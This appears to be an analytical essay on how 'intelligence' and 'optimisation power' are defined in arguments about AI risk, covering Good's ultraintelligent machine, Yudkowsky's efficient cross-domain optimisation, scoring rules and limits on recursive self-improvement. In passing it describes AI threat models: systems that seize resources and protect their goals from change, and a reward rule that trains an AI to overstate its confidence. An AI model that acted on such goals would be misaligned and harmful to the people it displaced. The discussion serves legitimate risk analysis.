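# Defining Intelligence and Optimisation Power in Arguments about AI Risk: Formal and Informal Concepts

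## The question and the terms it uses

Since the 1960s some statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that machines more intelligent than people could be dangerous. Their arguments depend on a few terms, chiefly "intelligence" and, in more recent writing, "optimisation power", which is roughly how strongly a process steers the world towards outcomes ranked high in some order of preference. Neither term has an exact definition that most researchers accept. People have still given dates and probabilities for the arrival of "human-level" machine intelligence, and some senior scientists in the field have replied that the phrase is too ill-defined for such forecasts.

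Many of these arguments go back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers added that a very capable machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reason to acquire resources and to keep its goals from changing (summarised in Yudkowsky 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). If all of this is right, a machine could do people enormous harm without being hostile to them, by taking resources they depend on.

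In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reached the more hopeful conclusion that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also called it the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky quotes the passage but stops just before this proviso, though most of the later worry is about whether it would hold.

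The definition is informal, but because it requires the machine to be ahead in *every* intellectual activity, Good did not need to decide how much skill at chess makes up for poor skill at conversation. However, the definition doesn't settle how to classify a machine that is far ahead in most activities and behind in a few, and "far" has no unit. It is also stricter than Good's inference needs, since the inference involves only one activity, the design of machines.

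### The experts' complaint

Some researchers have questioned whether "human-level" intelligence is a clear concept. From 2011 to 2013, Alexander Kruel interviewed researchers about AI risk for the community blog LessWrong. Gyrodiot (2020) later collected the interviews in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. An early version of the questionnaire asked by what year the respondent would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence". Several respondents rejected the question. *What is Intelligence?*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that works on AI risk, includes three of their replies. Pat Hayes, a past president of the AI society AAAI, did not accept the notion as "meaningful". William Uther did not think the term was "well defined", and Alan Bundy did not think the concept was "well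 formed".

Uther's fuller answer, in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, explains that the question wrongly treats intelligence as a one-dimensional quantity. Uther pointed out that machines already played chess better than the best humans, while no robot could tidy a child's bedroom. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, went further in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, calling intelligence extremely hard to define and "even harder to measure". Bentley added that in one sense all life on Earth has human-level intelligence, because it has evolved for just as long and is just as able to survive in its niche.

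In an interview, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, agreed that intelligence has many components, but he answered by substituting a more specific question about when AI will be able to do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. He gave a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Readers of the interview pointed out ambiguities in this question. One asked whether holding a door open counts as a job, since existing computers might already be able to do that, possibly even while switched off. Another asked whether a job done by one person should count as much as one done by millions.

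Kruel later reworded the question about dates, replacing "human-level" with "roughly as good as humans" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Pei Wang and J. Storrs Hall, two researchers who received this version, gave dates without protest, and one reader thought the new wording had improved the replies a lot. A third respondent, Paul Cohen, still wished that the answer were simple. The comparison is weak evidence, because it covers only a handful of people and different people answered each version, but it suggests that a list of abilities, without a formula, can remove part of the complaint.

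The complaint is also awkward for some who made it. Bentley called "human-level intelligence" a largely meaningless phrase. Then, when asked whether a human-level system might modify itself into a massively superhuman one, Bentley replied that it won't happen. If the phrase means too little to support a forecast, it can't support a denial either. Perhaps Bentley thought the forecast was false on any reading of the phrase, but that is a much bigger claim and needs its own argument.

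### Three ways to fix a word's meaning

A speaker can define a word by pointing to examples, describing the thing roughly, or giving a formula. The word "steep", said of a street, can be defined in all three ways.

An ostensive definition explains a term by pointing to examples. Someone could define "steep street" by standing at the foot of Baldwin Street in Dunedin, New Zealand, and saying that steep streets are streets like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains that such definitions depend on context and experience. In this case, the listener has to guess that the speaker means the slope and not the houses or the paving. But pointing works even when nobody can yet say what the examples have in common.

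A rough description of a steep street might be that it is tiring to walk up and alarming to drive down. Gwyn Headley, who lives in the Welsh town of Harlech, used something like this test when a car slid straight down a local street, Ffordd Pen Llech, with all four tyres locked. According to WGBH's *King of the Hill* (2019), that was when Headley first suspected that the street might be the steepest in the world. This kind of description covers streets the speaker has never seen, but whether a street fits it depends on the walker and the tyres, and many cases remain doubtful.

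A street's gradient is the height it gains divided by the horizontal distance over which it gains it. A street that climbs 3.5 metres over 10 horizontal metres has a gradient of 35%. This formula more or less settles how steep a straight street is, but on a curved street the result depends on which line is measured. In 2019 Guinness World Records took the title of steepest street from Baldwin Street, at 34.97%, and gave it to Ffordd Pen Llech, at 37.45%. Ffordd Pen Llech bends, and Toby Stoff, a Dunedin surveyor, objected that the measurement there followed the inside of a curve. The University of Otago notes that this would give a steeper figure than the centre line.

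Suppose that a street climbs 4 metres while making a quarter turn, with a radius of 10 metres at its centre line and 8 metres at its inner edge. The centre line is about 15.7 metres long and the inner edge only about 12.6, so the street's gradient is 25% or 32%, depending on which line the surveyor measures.

After a review, Guinness chose to measure steepness along the centre line of the road and gave the title back to Baldwin Street, according to Guinness World Records' *Baldwin Street in New Zealand reinstated as the world's steepest street*. UPI (2020) reported the new figures as 34.8% for Baldwin Street and 28.6% for Ffordd Pen Llech.

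Nobody in this dispute doubted that both streets were steep. Pointing or a rough description was enough to establish that, but ranking them required a formula. The formula "height over distance" did not specify the line along which to measure, and changing the line reversed the ranking. Surveyors had a good reason to use the centre line, because it treats straight and curved streets alike, but they knew this from experience of surveying and could not have learned it by thinking about the word "steep".

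People have tried to define intelligence by pointing to examples, by describing it roughly, and by writing formulas. Yudkowsky points to "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains", which can play chess, price bonds and invent guns. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter roughly describe it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a description that MIRI quotes. Adopting one of the several formulas in place of the everyday word, because it serves a science better, would be what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication.

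### Definition and measure

A definition settles what counts as an instance of something, while a measure gives an amount. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) illustrates the difference with aircraft. If flight is defined as getting off the ground, anyone can check whether a machine is flying. But a builder needs a measure of aerodynamic lift to calculate how much will raise the machine and how far the present design falls short.

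A concept can have a definition without a measure, or the reverse. The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, but checkmate has no degrees. Guinness ranked two streets by steepness without saying at what gradient a street becomes steep. Nilsson's substitute question has both a measure and a definition. The share of jobs that machines can do is the measure, and the 80% threshold turns it into a definition. The experts' complaint also involves both. Bundy objected that the concept is badly formed and Uther that it has no single scale, and a reply to one objection may not answer the other.

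Anyone who uses these terms in an argument about risk faces two questions. The first is whether to define them exactly at the start, so that the argument has a firm basis, or to wait until people better understand what they are defining. The second is whether any measure proposed so far works. A measure would be no better than the rough description if it gave absurd amounts in simple cases, or if its results reversed depending on a choice that nobody can justify.

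### The mathematics behind the measures

The proposed measures use a small stock of mathematical ideas, and a game of chess is enough to introduce most of them.

A player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. This ranking is a *preference ordering*, which lists outcomes from worse to better but doesn't specify how much better one is than another.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number that shows how much better it is than the others. One player might have utilities of 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a win. Another, who needs only a draw to take the tournament, might have 0, 0.9 and 1. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, but they value the offer of a draw differently when playing on is equally likely to bring a win or a loss. The *expected utility* of playing on is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, which is 0.5 for both players.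 A draw is also worth 0.5 to the first player, who is therefore indifferent, but it is worth 0.9 to the second, who accepts.

The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. If we multiply the first player's numbers by 5 and add 3, they become 3, 5.5 and 8. Playing on is now worth 5.5, the same as the draw, so the player is still indifferent between them, and every other choice stays the same too. But 8 is not twice 5.5, so "a win is twice as good as a draw" is not a fact about this player. We also can't use the numbers to tell whether one player's win is worth more than another's. Yudkowsky gave this as a reason not to equate a system's intelligence with the average utility it achieves, at least when comparing systems that have different goals.

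A *probability distribution* gives every possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose someone who picks moves at random against a weak chess program loses 60 games in 64, draws 3 and wins 1. The distribution is then 60/64 for a loss, 3/64 for a draw and 1/64 for a win.

*Logarithms* make small probabilities easier to handle. The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power of 2 that equals it, so the logarithm of 64 is 6. For a probability $p$, $-\log_2 p$ is the number of times one must halve 1 to reach $p$, and each halving is one *bit*. The random player's win has a probability of 1/64, which is 6 bits. A draw or better has a probability of 4/64, or 1/16, which is 4 bits. A loss is so likely that it comes to less than a tenth of a bit. Multiplying probabilities adds their bits, so winning two independent games has a probability of 1/4,096, which is 12 bits. A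 chance of one in a million is about 20 bits.

*Kolmogorov complexity* measures how simple an object is by the length, usually in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has a very low complexity, since a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints it has to contain nearly the whole record. There are fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

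The choice of reference machine matters somewhat as the choice of line did in Harlech. Switching from one general-purpose machine to another can change every string's complexity, but never by more than a fixed amount that depends only on the two machines. That amount is negligible for a string of a million digits but may outweigh everything else for a string of twenty. Kolmogorov complexity is also hard to use in practice because no program can compute it for every object. Finding a program that prints a string shows that the string's complexity is at most that program's length, but there is generally no way to rule out a shorter program.

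## Intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation: a working definition

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed that people discussing AI should use the word "intelligence" to mean *efficient cross-domain optimisation*. MIRI later adopted this as a working definition, one that is deliberately imprecise but good enough to use for now. Unlike Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which requires the machine to outdo people, Yudkowsky's definition doesn't mention people, so it can apply to an insect or to a machine unlike any animal.

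### The three steps

The definition starts from optimisation power, the ability to steer towards preferred outcomes. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two examples. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could steer a game towards positions it labelled as wins even while Kasparov tried to steer it elsewhere. Natural selection also steers, though it has no mind, by producing organisms that are far better at replicating themselves than anything a random string of DNA would produce. A landslide can have large effects, such as destroying a village, but it has no optimisation power in this sense because it would not change course to reach the village if a wall diverted it.

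A system can steer very well and still do only one thing. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The second step therefore requires optimisation across many domains, which excludes Deep Blue. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of Luke Muehlhauser's online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, made the same point about two well-known systems of its day. IBM's Watson could beat people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and WolframAlpha could process computable knowledge better than people can, but either would be helpless if someone dropped it in a lake or expected it to find its own electricity.

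Natural selection passes this second test, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. Yudkowsky added the third step, efficiency, to distinguish natural selection from human engineering, which is faster and needs far less computation. Although people can't yet build a butterfly, he called evolution stupid by human standards in *Optimization* (2008) because it uses the time and material of a whole planet's ecosystem. He also rejected a senior AI researcher's suggestion of measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. These are resources, and a system that needs more of them to get the same result is less intelligent by this definition.

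The definition sets no threshold for any of its steps and doesn't define "domain". Deep Blue looks slightly broader if chess openings and chess endgames count as separate domains than if chess counts as one. Yudkowsky also warned that he had invented the definition for other purposes and that it might not suit arguments about the intelligence explosion. Historical records don't usually show how small a target a search process has hit.

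### Performance instead of mechanism

Yudkowsky suspects that engineers are efficient because they can reason about many possible designs at once without trying each one, but he treats this as a hypothesis about human intelligence and leaves it out of the definition. Muehlhauser defended the same approach in 2013, when he gave MIRI's version of the definition as "optimization power divided by resources used". He preferred to define intelligence by externally measurable performance, whether it comes from consciousness, brute-force calculation or something else, because performance is usually what people care about. An employer wants to know whether a machine can replace a worker, and someone worried about an intelligence explosion wants to know whether it can improve its own abilities without help.

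The two versions use "optimization power" differently. Muehlhauser uses the term for the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so it already includes breadth. For Yudkowsky, a system can have optimisation power in a single domain, and intelligence also requires breadth. If we put Yudkowsky's narrower notion into Muehlhauser's formula, a chess program that uses few resources could count as highly intelligent.

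Defining intelligence by performance also leaves out character. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) pointed out that people associate intelligence with good traits and expect intelligent people to be honest. They thought this association had misled even J. Storrs Hall, who suggested that machines might be more moral than people and cited, as partial evidence, that people with high IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore replaced "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", which doesn't suggest modesty or honesty.

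### Dividing by resources

Muehlhauser begins his argument for the division by imagining that Bill Gates gives someone ten billion dollars. The money would make that person much better at achieving goals in a wide range of environments, but we wouldn't normally say it had made them more intelligent. The economist Robin Hanson had already raised this problem in a reply to Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power*, asking what distinguishes optimisation from wealth and power. Another reader objected that if resources aren't counted, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search.

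Dividing by resources accounts for the money but can overcorrect. A sensible recipient makes the most useful purchases first, so the last billion adds less than the first. If the recipient spends everything, optimisation power rises by a smaller proportion than spending does, and the ratio falls. By this measure, the gift has made the recipient less intelligent, which is no more plausible than the result Muehlhauser wanted to avoid.

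This effect can be very large if we measure optimisation power in bits, where each bit halves the chance that a random attempt would do at least as well. The best of a thousand random attempts will typically be in about the top thousandth of possibilities, which is 10 bits. The best of a million will typically be in about the top millionth, which is 20 bits. Both searches guess blindly, but the second gains only 1/500 as many bits per attempt.

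Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that the division was "very naive". He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed. A comparison with blind guessing supports him, since doubling the number of guesses adds only about one bit, whereas the second mind used twice the computation to hit a target about a trillion times smaller. But as one reader noted, we don't know how either mind would do with the other's amount of computation. The first might improve enormously with another trillion operations, and the second might not work at all with only one trillion.

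Hanson proposed using a production function instead, which gives a system's output on a task for every combination of inputs and features. We could then ask how much more output one more unit of some input would bring. Yudkowsky replied that this also divides an output by a resource, and he doubted that it was much less naive. But Hanson's approach handles the ten billion dollars better. The gift moves the recipient to a different point on the same curve, so we don't have to conclude that the recipient has become cleverer or stupider.

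To draw such a curve, we need units for the inputs and the outputs. Computing time is easy to measure, because one second on a processor is as good as another. Ideas are much harder to measure. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and if a writer draws on a thousand memories to write an essay, it isn't clear how much input that counts as. Economists would use market prices, but Yudkowsky objected that someone still has to do the valuing, and that "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations". An economy's own prices are especially unhelpful for measuring how intelligent that economy is.

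It is also unclear what should count as a resource. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then achieve far more than Einstein. The division gives roughly the right result if the money counts as a resource, but if only the password counts, the idiot qualifies as a genius for achieving a great deal with a few characters. We could count all useful knowledge as a resource, but then most of what engineers learn in training would count against their intelligence.

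A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* suggested a definition from decision theory: something is a resource for an agent if it could serve several of the agent's goals and spending it on one makes it unavailable for the others. A resource's worth to the agent therefore depends on what else the agent could use it for, and so on what the agent ultimately wants. Suppose a program wants only to win its current game of chess. It has no other use for electricity, so it gives up nothing by running every processor it can reach. We may call that wasteful because we have other uses for the electricity. The reader concluded that it never makes sense to ask how efficiently an agent pursues its *final* goals. If the agent wastes something that matters to those goals, it will achieve less of what it wants, and dividing its achievement by the resources it used would count the same loss twice.

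This is a serious difficulty for Yudkowsky, who wanted to compare minds that have different goals. If each mind sets its own prices, the ratios have no common unit. If an observer sets them, the ranking depends on the observer. He admitted that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking. For example, there could be no ranking between two minds if one needs more memory but less time than the other.

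The partial ordering is still enough for the comparison Yudkowsky used the third step to make. He argued that human engineers, given 3.85 billion years and 10<sup>44</sup> experiments, would produce things far superior to anything in biology. Nobody can run that test, but it compares human engineering with evolution on equal resources, so it doesn't require weighing one resource against another.

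### Systems that cannot act

A chess program depends on someone or something to carry out its moves. If the operator goes home, the program can still do the same calculations, but it no longer steers the game. Read literally, the definition implies that the program's intelligence at chess has dropped to zero.

Another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* described a more extreme case, a vastly intelligent AI that has electrical power and all kinds of sensors but no internet connection, robot arm or human contact. It can't steer anything, so the definition seems to imply that it isn't intelligent. That would be awkward for anyone concerned with risk, because the AI's measured intelligence would jump from zero to enormous when somebody connected it to the internet, although nothing inside the machine had changed.

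The natural solution is to ask what the system *would* achieve if it had some way to act. Yudkowsky seems to have meant something like this, because he denied high intelligence to anything that couldn't build a wooden wagon "even if it wanted to, and had hands". But the connection between the system and its means of acting has to be simple, and we have to choose it in advance. Otherwise, a clever enough scheme could translate the ticking of a clock into excellent chess moves, and all the skill would be in the scheme. This solution also gives up some of what Muehlhauser liked about defining intelligence by performance, since an outsider can't measure the performance of a machine that has never been able to act.

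Stock markets act constantly, and their prices contain a lot of information about companies, but it is hard to say which outcomes a market prefers. If it has no preference ordering, it has no optimisation power, however informative its prices are.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares allowed for such cases in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which divides the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. A section of the book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, gives the stock market as an example of narrow prediction and the chess program Stockfish as an example of narrow steering. It compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. This definition still describes intelligence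 by what it does, though the words "prediction and steering" don't refer to breadth across domains or efficient use of resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares separate prediction from steering because they think only prediction has an objective standard. Suppose an AI thinks an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and its trainers set its reward equal to the probability it gave to the true outcome. If it reports 80% and 20%, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64, which omits the second term.) If it claims to be certain, its average reward is 0.8, so this rule trains it to exaggerate its confidence.

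The trainers can avoid this by using the logarithm of the probability. An honest report of 80% then has an average score of

$$0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx -0.72 \text{ bits.}$$

Reporting 60% gives an average score of about −0.85 and reporting 99% gives about −1.34, while claiming certainty risks an infinite penalty. The AI does best by reporting what it believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

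The logarithmic rule also gives the same total however we divide up the predictions. Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* uses the example of a light that flashes in different colours. A forecaster gives a 60% chance to green on the first flash and, after seeing green, a 25% chance to blue on the second. If both come true, the scores are about −0.74 and −2 bits, which add up to −2.74. A single prediction of green followed by blue, with a probability of 15%, also scores about −2.74.

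Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that, roughly speaking, there is only one really good way to score predictions, though many statisticians would disagree. The most popular proper rule is the quadratic one, which penalises a forecaster by the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, proves that when there are more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. He argues that this is a virtue, because other rules can penalise a forecaster for opinions the events never tested. Suppose Amy and Beatrice agree about a coin but disagree about a die that someone will roll only if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the quadratic rule can still score Amy as less accurate than Beatrice because of her view of the die.

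The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose it rains on one day out of ten, and one forecaster gave rain a one-in-a-million chance every day while another gave it 30%. If we add up the squared errors over the ten days, the first forecaster has a total penalty of about 1.0 and the second 1.3, so the first does better. Under the logarithmic rule, the second does better, with a penalty of 6.4 bits against about 20 for the first.

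Whichever proper scoring rule we choose, however, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Two minds with the same information will therefore tend to agree as they get better at prediction.

Two minds that keep getting better at steering need not agree at all. Opposing generals may be equally skilled and want opposite results. In mathematical terms, steering has a *free parameter*, a setting that the theory leaves open, and in this case the setting is the destination. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which they take to imply, roughly, that any agent either pursues its goals inefficiently or acts as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. The evidence can show that the beliefs are wrong, but the utility function can be almost anything. (Strictly, von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities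 as given. Leonard Savage later derived beliefs and utilities together.)

The fox in Aesop's fable jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides that they must be sour. It lets its chance of getting the grapes affect how much it values them. Yudkowsky and Soares add a rabbit that could fetch the grapes for a tiny fee, which the fox refuses to pay. If the fox wanted the grapes, it is passing up a bargain, and if it didn't, it wasted energy jumping for them.

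More data and computing power may therefore correct an AI system's mistaken predictions, but they won't by themselves correct its goals. A system built only to predict might also still need to steer, that is, to choose actions that bring about particular outcomes. Making better predictions about physics, for example, requires designing experiments and changing plans when an experiment's magnets turn out to be too weak.

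### Davies's complaint

*Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, an essay by Oscar Davies, criticises this account of intelligence as vague. As far as Davies can tell, Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" to mean more or less the ability to do the sorts of things that computers do, so their claim that computers will be intelligent is a tautology. He also accuses them of alternating between offering definitions and saying that nobody knows what intelligence is. He has complained, too, that they appeal to "various formal results" without saying which. (A different objection, from Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, is that putting steering into the definition assumes the book's conclusion.)

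The complaint about formal results is mistaken, since the supplement section containing the phrase goes on to discuss logarithmic scoring and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The charge of tautology is also weak. Generals predict and steer, and Yudkowsky developed the earlier definition partly from beavers and natural selection. If computers turn out to be good at the same work, that is a discovery about computers. However, Davies is right that a definition can't show that they will be, so Yudkowsky and Soares need separate evidence.

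Another section of the supplement, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, responds to the charge of inconsistency. It treats "intelligence" as a label for something that people have observed but don't yet understand well. In thirty years humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees none, and the difference has something to do with their brains. The label refers to what those brains can do, not how they do it, so there is no contradiction in describing what intelligence does while admitting that nobody knows how it works. People could likewise recognise and make fire long before they knew any chemistry.

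The charge of vagueness is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky and Soares can measure how well a system predicts once they have chosen a scoring rule. For steering, they use a theorem that assigns a utility function to any efficient agent, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to measure how much steering the agent has done.

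## The case for leaving the concepts informal at first

Yudkowsky would start from a rough idea of intelligence and look for a better definition as part of the research. He has argued against the reverse order, in which he and Soares would try to answer Davies with an exact measure of steering before saying anything more about it. Between them, he and Muehlhauser argue that a definition is already part of a theory, that most sciences arrive at exact definitions late, and that a machine can do harm whatever we call it.

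### Definitions and theories

Yudkowsky imagines early scientists asking why fire is hot. Someone wants to know exactly what they mean by "fire". They could answer that fire is the release of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off. Yudkowsky calls this presumptuous. He would rather say that fire is the bright, hot, orange-red stuff coming out of that heap of sticks, and keep phlogiston for explaining why it is hot.

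If the scientists had defined fire in terms of phlogiston, which doesn't exist, they would have had to conclude, once chemists understood oxygen, that there had never been any fires. By pointing at burning sticks instead, they could revise their explanation of fire and still be talking about the same thing.

However, pointing to examples of intelligence also relies on an assumption. Yudkowsky assumes that his examples, such as playing chess, have something important in common, which Uther and others doubted. The best reply is that this assumption is easier to give up than a formal definition. If chess turns out to have little to do with the other examples, we can take it off the list. Someone who has spent years proving theorems about a formula has more to lose by abandoning it, and may defend it for that reason.

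Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was even less willing to define the word. In *Intelligence*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, an imaginary critic demands a precise definition, and Minsky replies that authors should use words as other people do. He suggests that "intelligence" is our name for whichever of the mind's problem-solving processes we don't yet understand, and he is happy for its meaning to change as psychologists learn more. This definition is too loose for an argument about risk, because engineers could make a machine unintelligent in Minsky's sense just by working out how it functions, without making it any less dangerous.

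### How other fields reached their definitions

Muehlhauser's 2013 essay for MIRI quotes Bertrand Russell's view that nobody can start with anything precise and that precision has to come along the way. The physicist Milan Ćirković gives the example of number, which mathematicians didn't properly define until they had developed axiomatic set theory in the twentieth century. W. W. Sawyer gives the example of √−1, which saved work and gave correct results, so mathematicians used it for two hundred years before they could say what it meant.

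The equation $x^3 = 15x + 4$ shows how this was possible. A sixteenth-century formula for such equations gives

$$x = \sqrt[3]{2+\sqrt{-121}} + \sqrt[3]{2-\sqrt{-121}},$$

which looks meaningless, since no ordinary number has a negative square. But suppose we treat √−1 as a number whose square is −1. Then $(2+\sqrt{-1})^3$ comes to $2+11\sqrt{-1}$, which is the same as $2+\sqrt{-121}$. The two cube roots are therefore $2+\sqrt{-1}$ and $2-\sqrt{-1}$, and they add up to 4. Anyone can check that 4 solves the equation, because 64 = 60 + 4.

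The mathematicians lacked a definition, but they had exact rules for calculating and an independent way to check the results. People who reason about intelligence have no such rules. Muehlhauser's examples also include only concepts that turned out well. A fair sample would include vague ideas that scientists eventually abandoned, and cases where an early, exact definition helped, such as Shannon's definition of information.

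Muehlhauser's other example, the self-driving car, is closer to AI. Since the 1930s people have used the term for very different machines. It isn't obvious whether the term covers a car that follows a buried cable, or the Navlab car that crossed the United States in 1995 and drove itself for 98.2% of the trip. By 2013 Google's cars had driven more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but they still had trouble with snow. Engineers made this progress without settling what counts as self-driving.

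But the engineers did have exact measures, as Muehlhauser concedes in a footnote, including accident rates, speeds and the share of a trip that a car could manage alone. They could see that managing 98.2% of a trip was better than managing 90% without deciding whether either was enough. The example therefore shows only that a field with exact measures can do without a definition. Muehlhauser answers that AI researchers have plenty of exact measures too, and that in both fields it was hard to know how much each one contributed to the final goal. Such measures may be enough for people building AI, but someone predicting an intelligence explosion still has to explain which of them would rise, and why a rise in one would cause a rise in another.

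### Harm without a definition

Yudkowsky once debated the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who argued that calling computers intelligent would encourage people to behave more mechanically. Yudkowsky asked whether Lanier would still refuse to call a program intelligent if it wrote another program whose successors eventually flew to Alpha Centauri and started building a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy. Yudkowsky's point was that anything able to do this matters, whatever we call it.

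The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly points out that a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand its chemistry. If machines covered the Earth with their own infrastructure and their waste heat boiled the oceans, we would die even if we had never agreed on a definition of "intelligence".

The forest fire comparison shows that the lack of a definition doesn't protect us. Davies could accept this, because the comparison gives no reason to think that we are in danger. People in a forest fire can see the fire, while critics of the risk arguments doubt that machines of the kind described will ever exist.

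A more useful response is to restate the argument in other terms and see whether it still works. The philosopher David Chalmers defended a version of Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010), and two years later he answered 26 commentaries on it in *The Singularity: A Reply*. Some critics thought real intelligence required understanding, not just information processing. Chalmers answers that they can substitute "understanding" for "intelligence" throughout, since systems with more understanding could still create systems with even more. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise would be distorted by their human point of view. Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so the conclusion would still be important.

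The substitution works only if having more of the chosen ability makes a system better at designing systems that have still more of it. This is plausible for engineering skill but much less plausible for skill at chess.

In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, another section of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mind is more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but admit that they can't quantify environments well enough to make this a formal definition. They find this unsatisfying and wish people understood general intelligence better before trying to build it. They think a rough concept is enough to recognise a danger, but may not be enough to build the dangerous thing safely.

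### A theorem about the wrong quantity

An early example of reasoning with a rough concept is the mathematician John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. He thought such machines had a critical level of "complication", but he described complication without defining it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Kolmogorov complexity, which came later, can make the threshold exact by defining it as the length of the shortest description of a machine that reproduces itself.

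This looks like another success for defining a concept late, though the exact version loses part of what von Neumann had in mind. He believed that machines above the threshold could build machines more complicated than themselves. If complication means Kolmogorov complexity, an isolated machine can hardly do this.

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that a system could improve itself, use the improvement to improve itself further, and so on. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), the computer scientist Matt Mahoney listed among the arguments against it that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Later that year Mahoney proposed a formal definition of self-improvement in a paper that Yampolskiy summarises in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. A goal is a function that scores every output,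 and one program improves on another if, roughly, it does better at the same goal. A program is self-improving if it outputs a better program, which outputs a better one still, without end.

Mahoney then proved that the complexity of the programs grows at most as the logarithm of their number. The idea of the proof is simple. To produce the $n$th program, we need only the first program and the number $n$, because we can run the first program to get the second, run that to get the third, and stop when we reach the $n$th. Writing down $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so

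$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + \log_2 n + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity. The number one million takes 20 bits to write and one billion takes 30. After a billion generations of improvement, then, the program could be only about 30 bits more complex than at the start, apart from the smaller terms. The same reasoning applies to the state of any isolated, deterministic system after a given number of steps.

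Yampolskiy concludes that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. But the theorem is about complexity, and a system can become far more capable without becoming more complex. Chess programs use tables that give the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. The tables fill terabytes, but a fairly short program can generate them by working backwards from the possible checkmates, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. A program that has worked out the tables has gained almost nothing by Mahoney's measure of complexity, even though it can instantly answer questions that would have taken it an enormous amount of calculation before.

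A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a LessWrong post about a later version of the argument, explains that the argument fails because real machines have limited time. With unlimited time, a machine could already simulate any machine it can build, but the new machine might run much faster than the simulation.

Complexity can also rise without any gain in ability. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Complexity and Intelligence* notes that a program could increase its Kolmogorov complexity by taking in "a bucket of random bits". He also imagines a short program, with a complexity of perhaps 400 bits, that simulates a universe in which life evolves and civilisations spread between galaxies. All their science would add nothing to the program's complexity.

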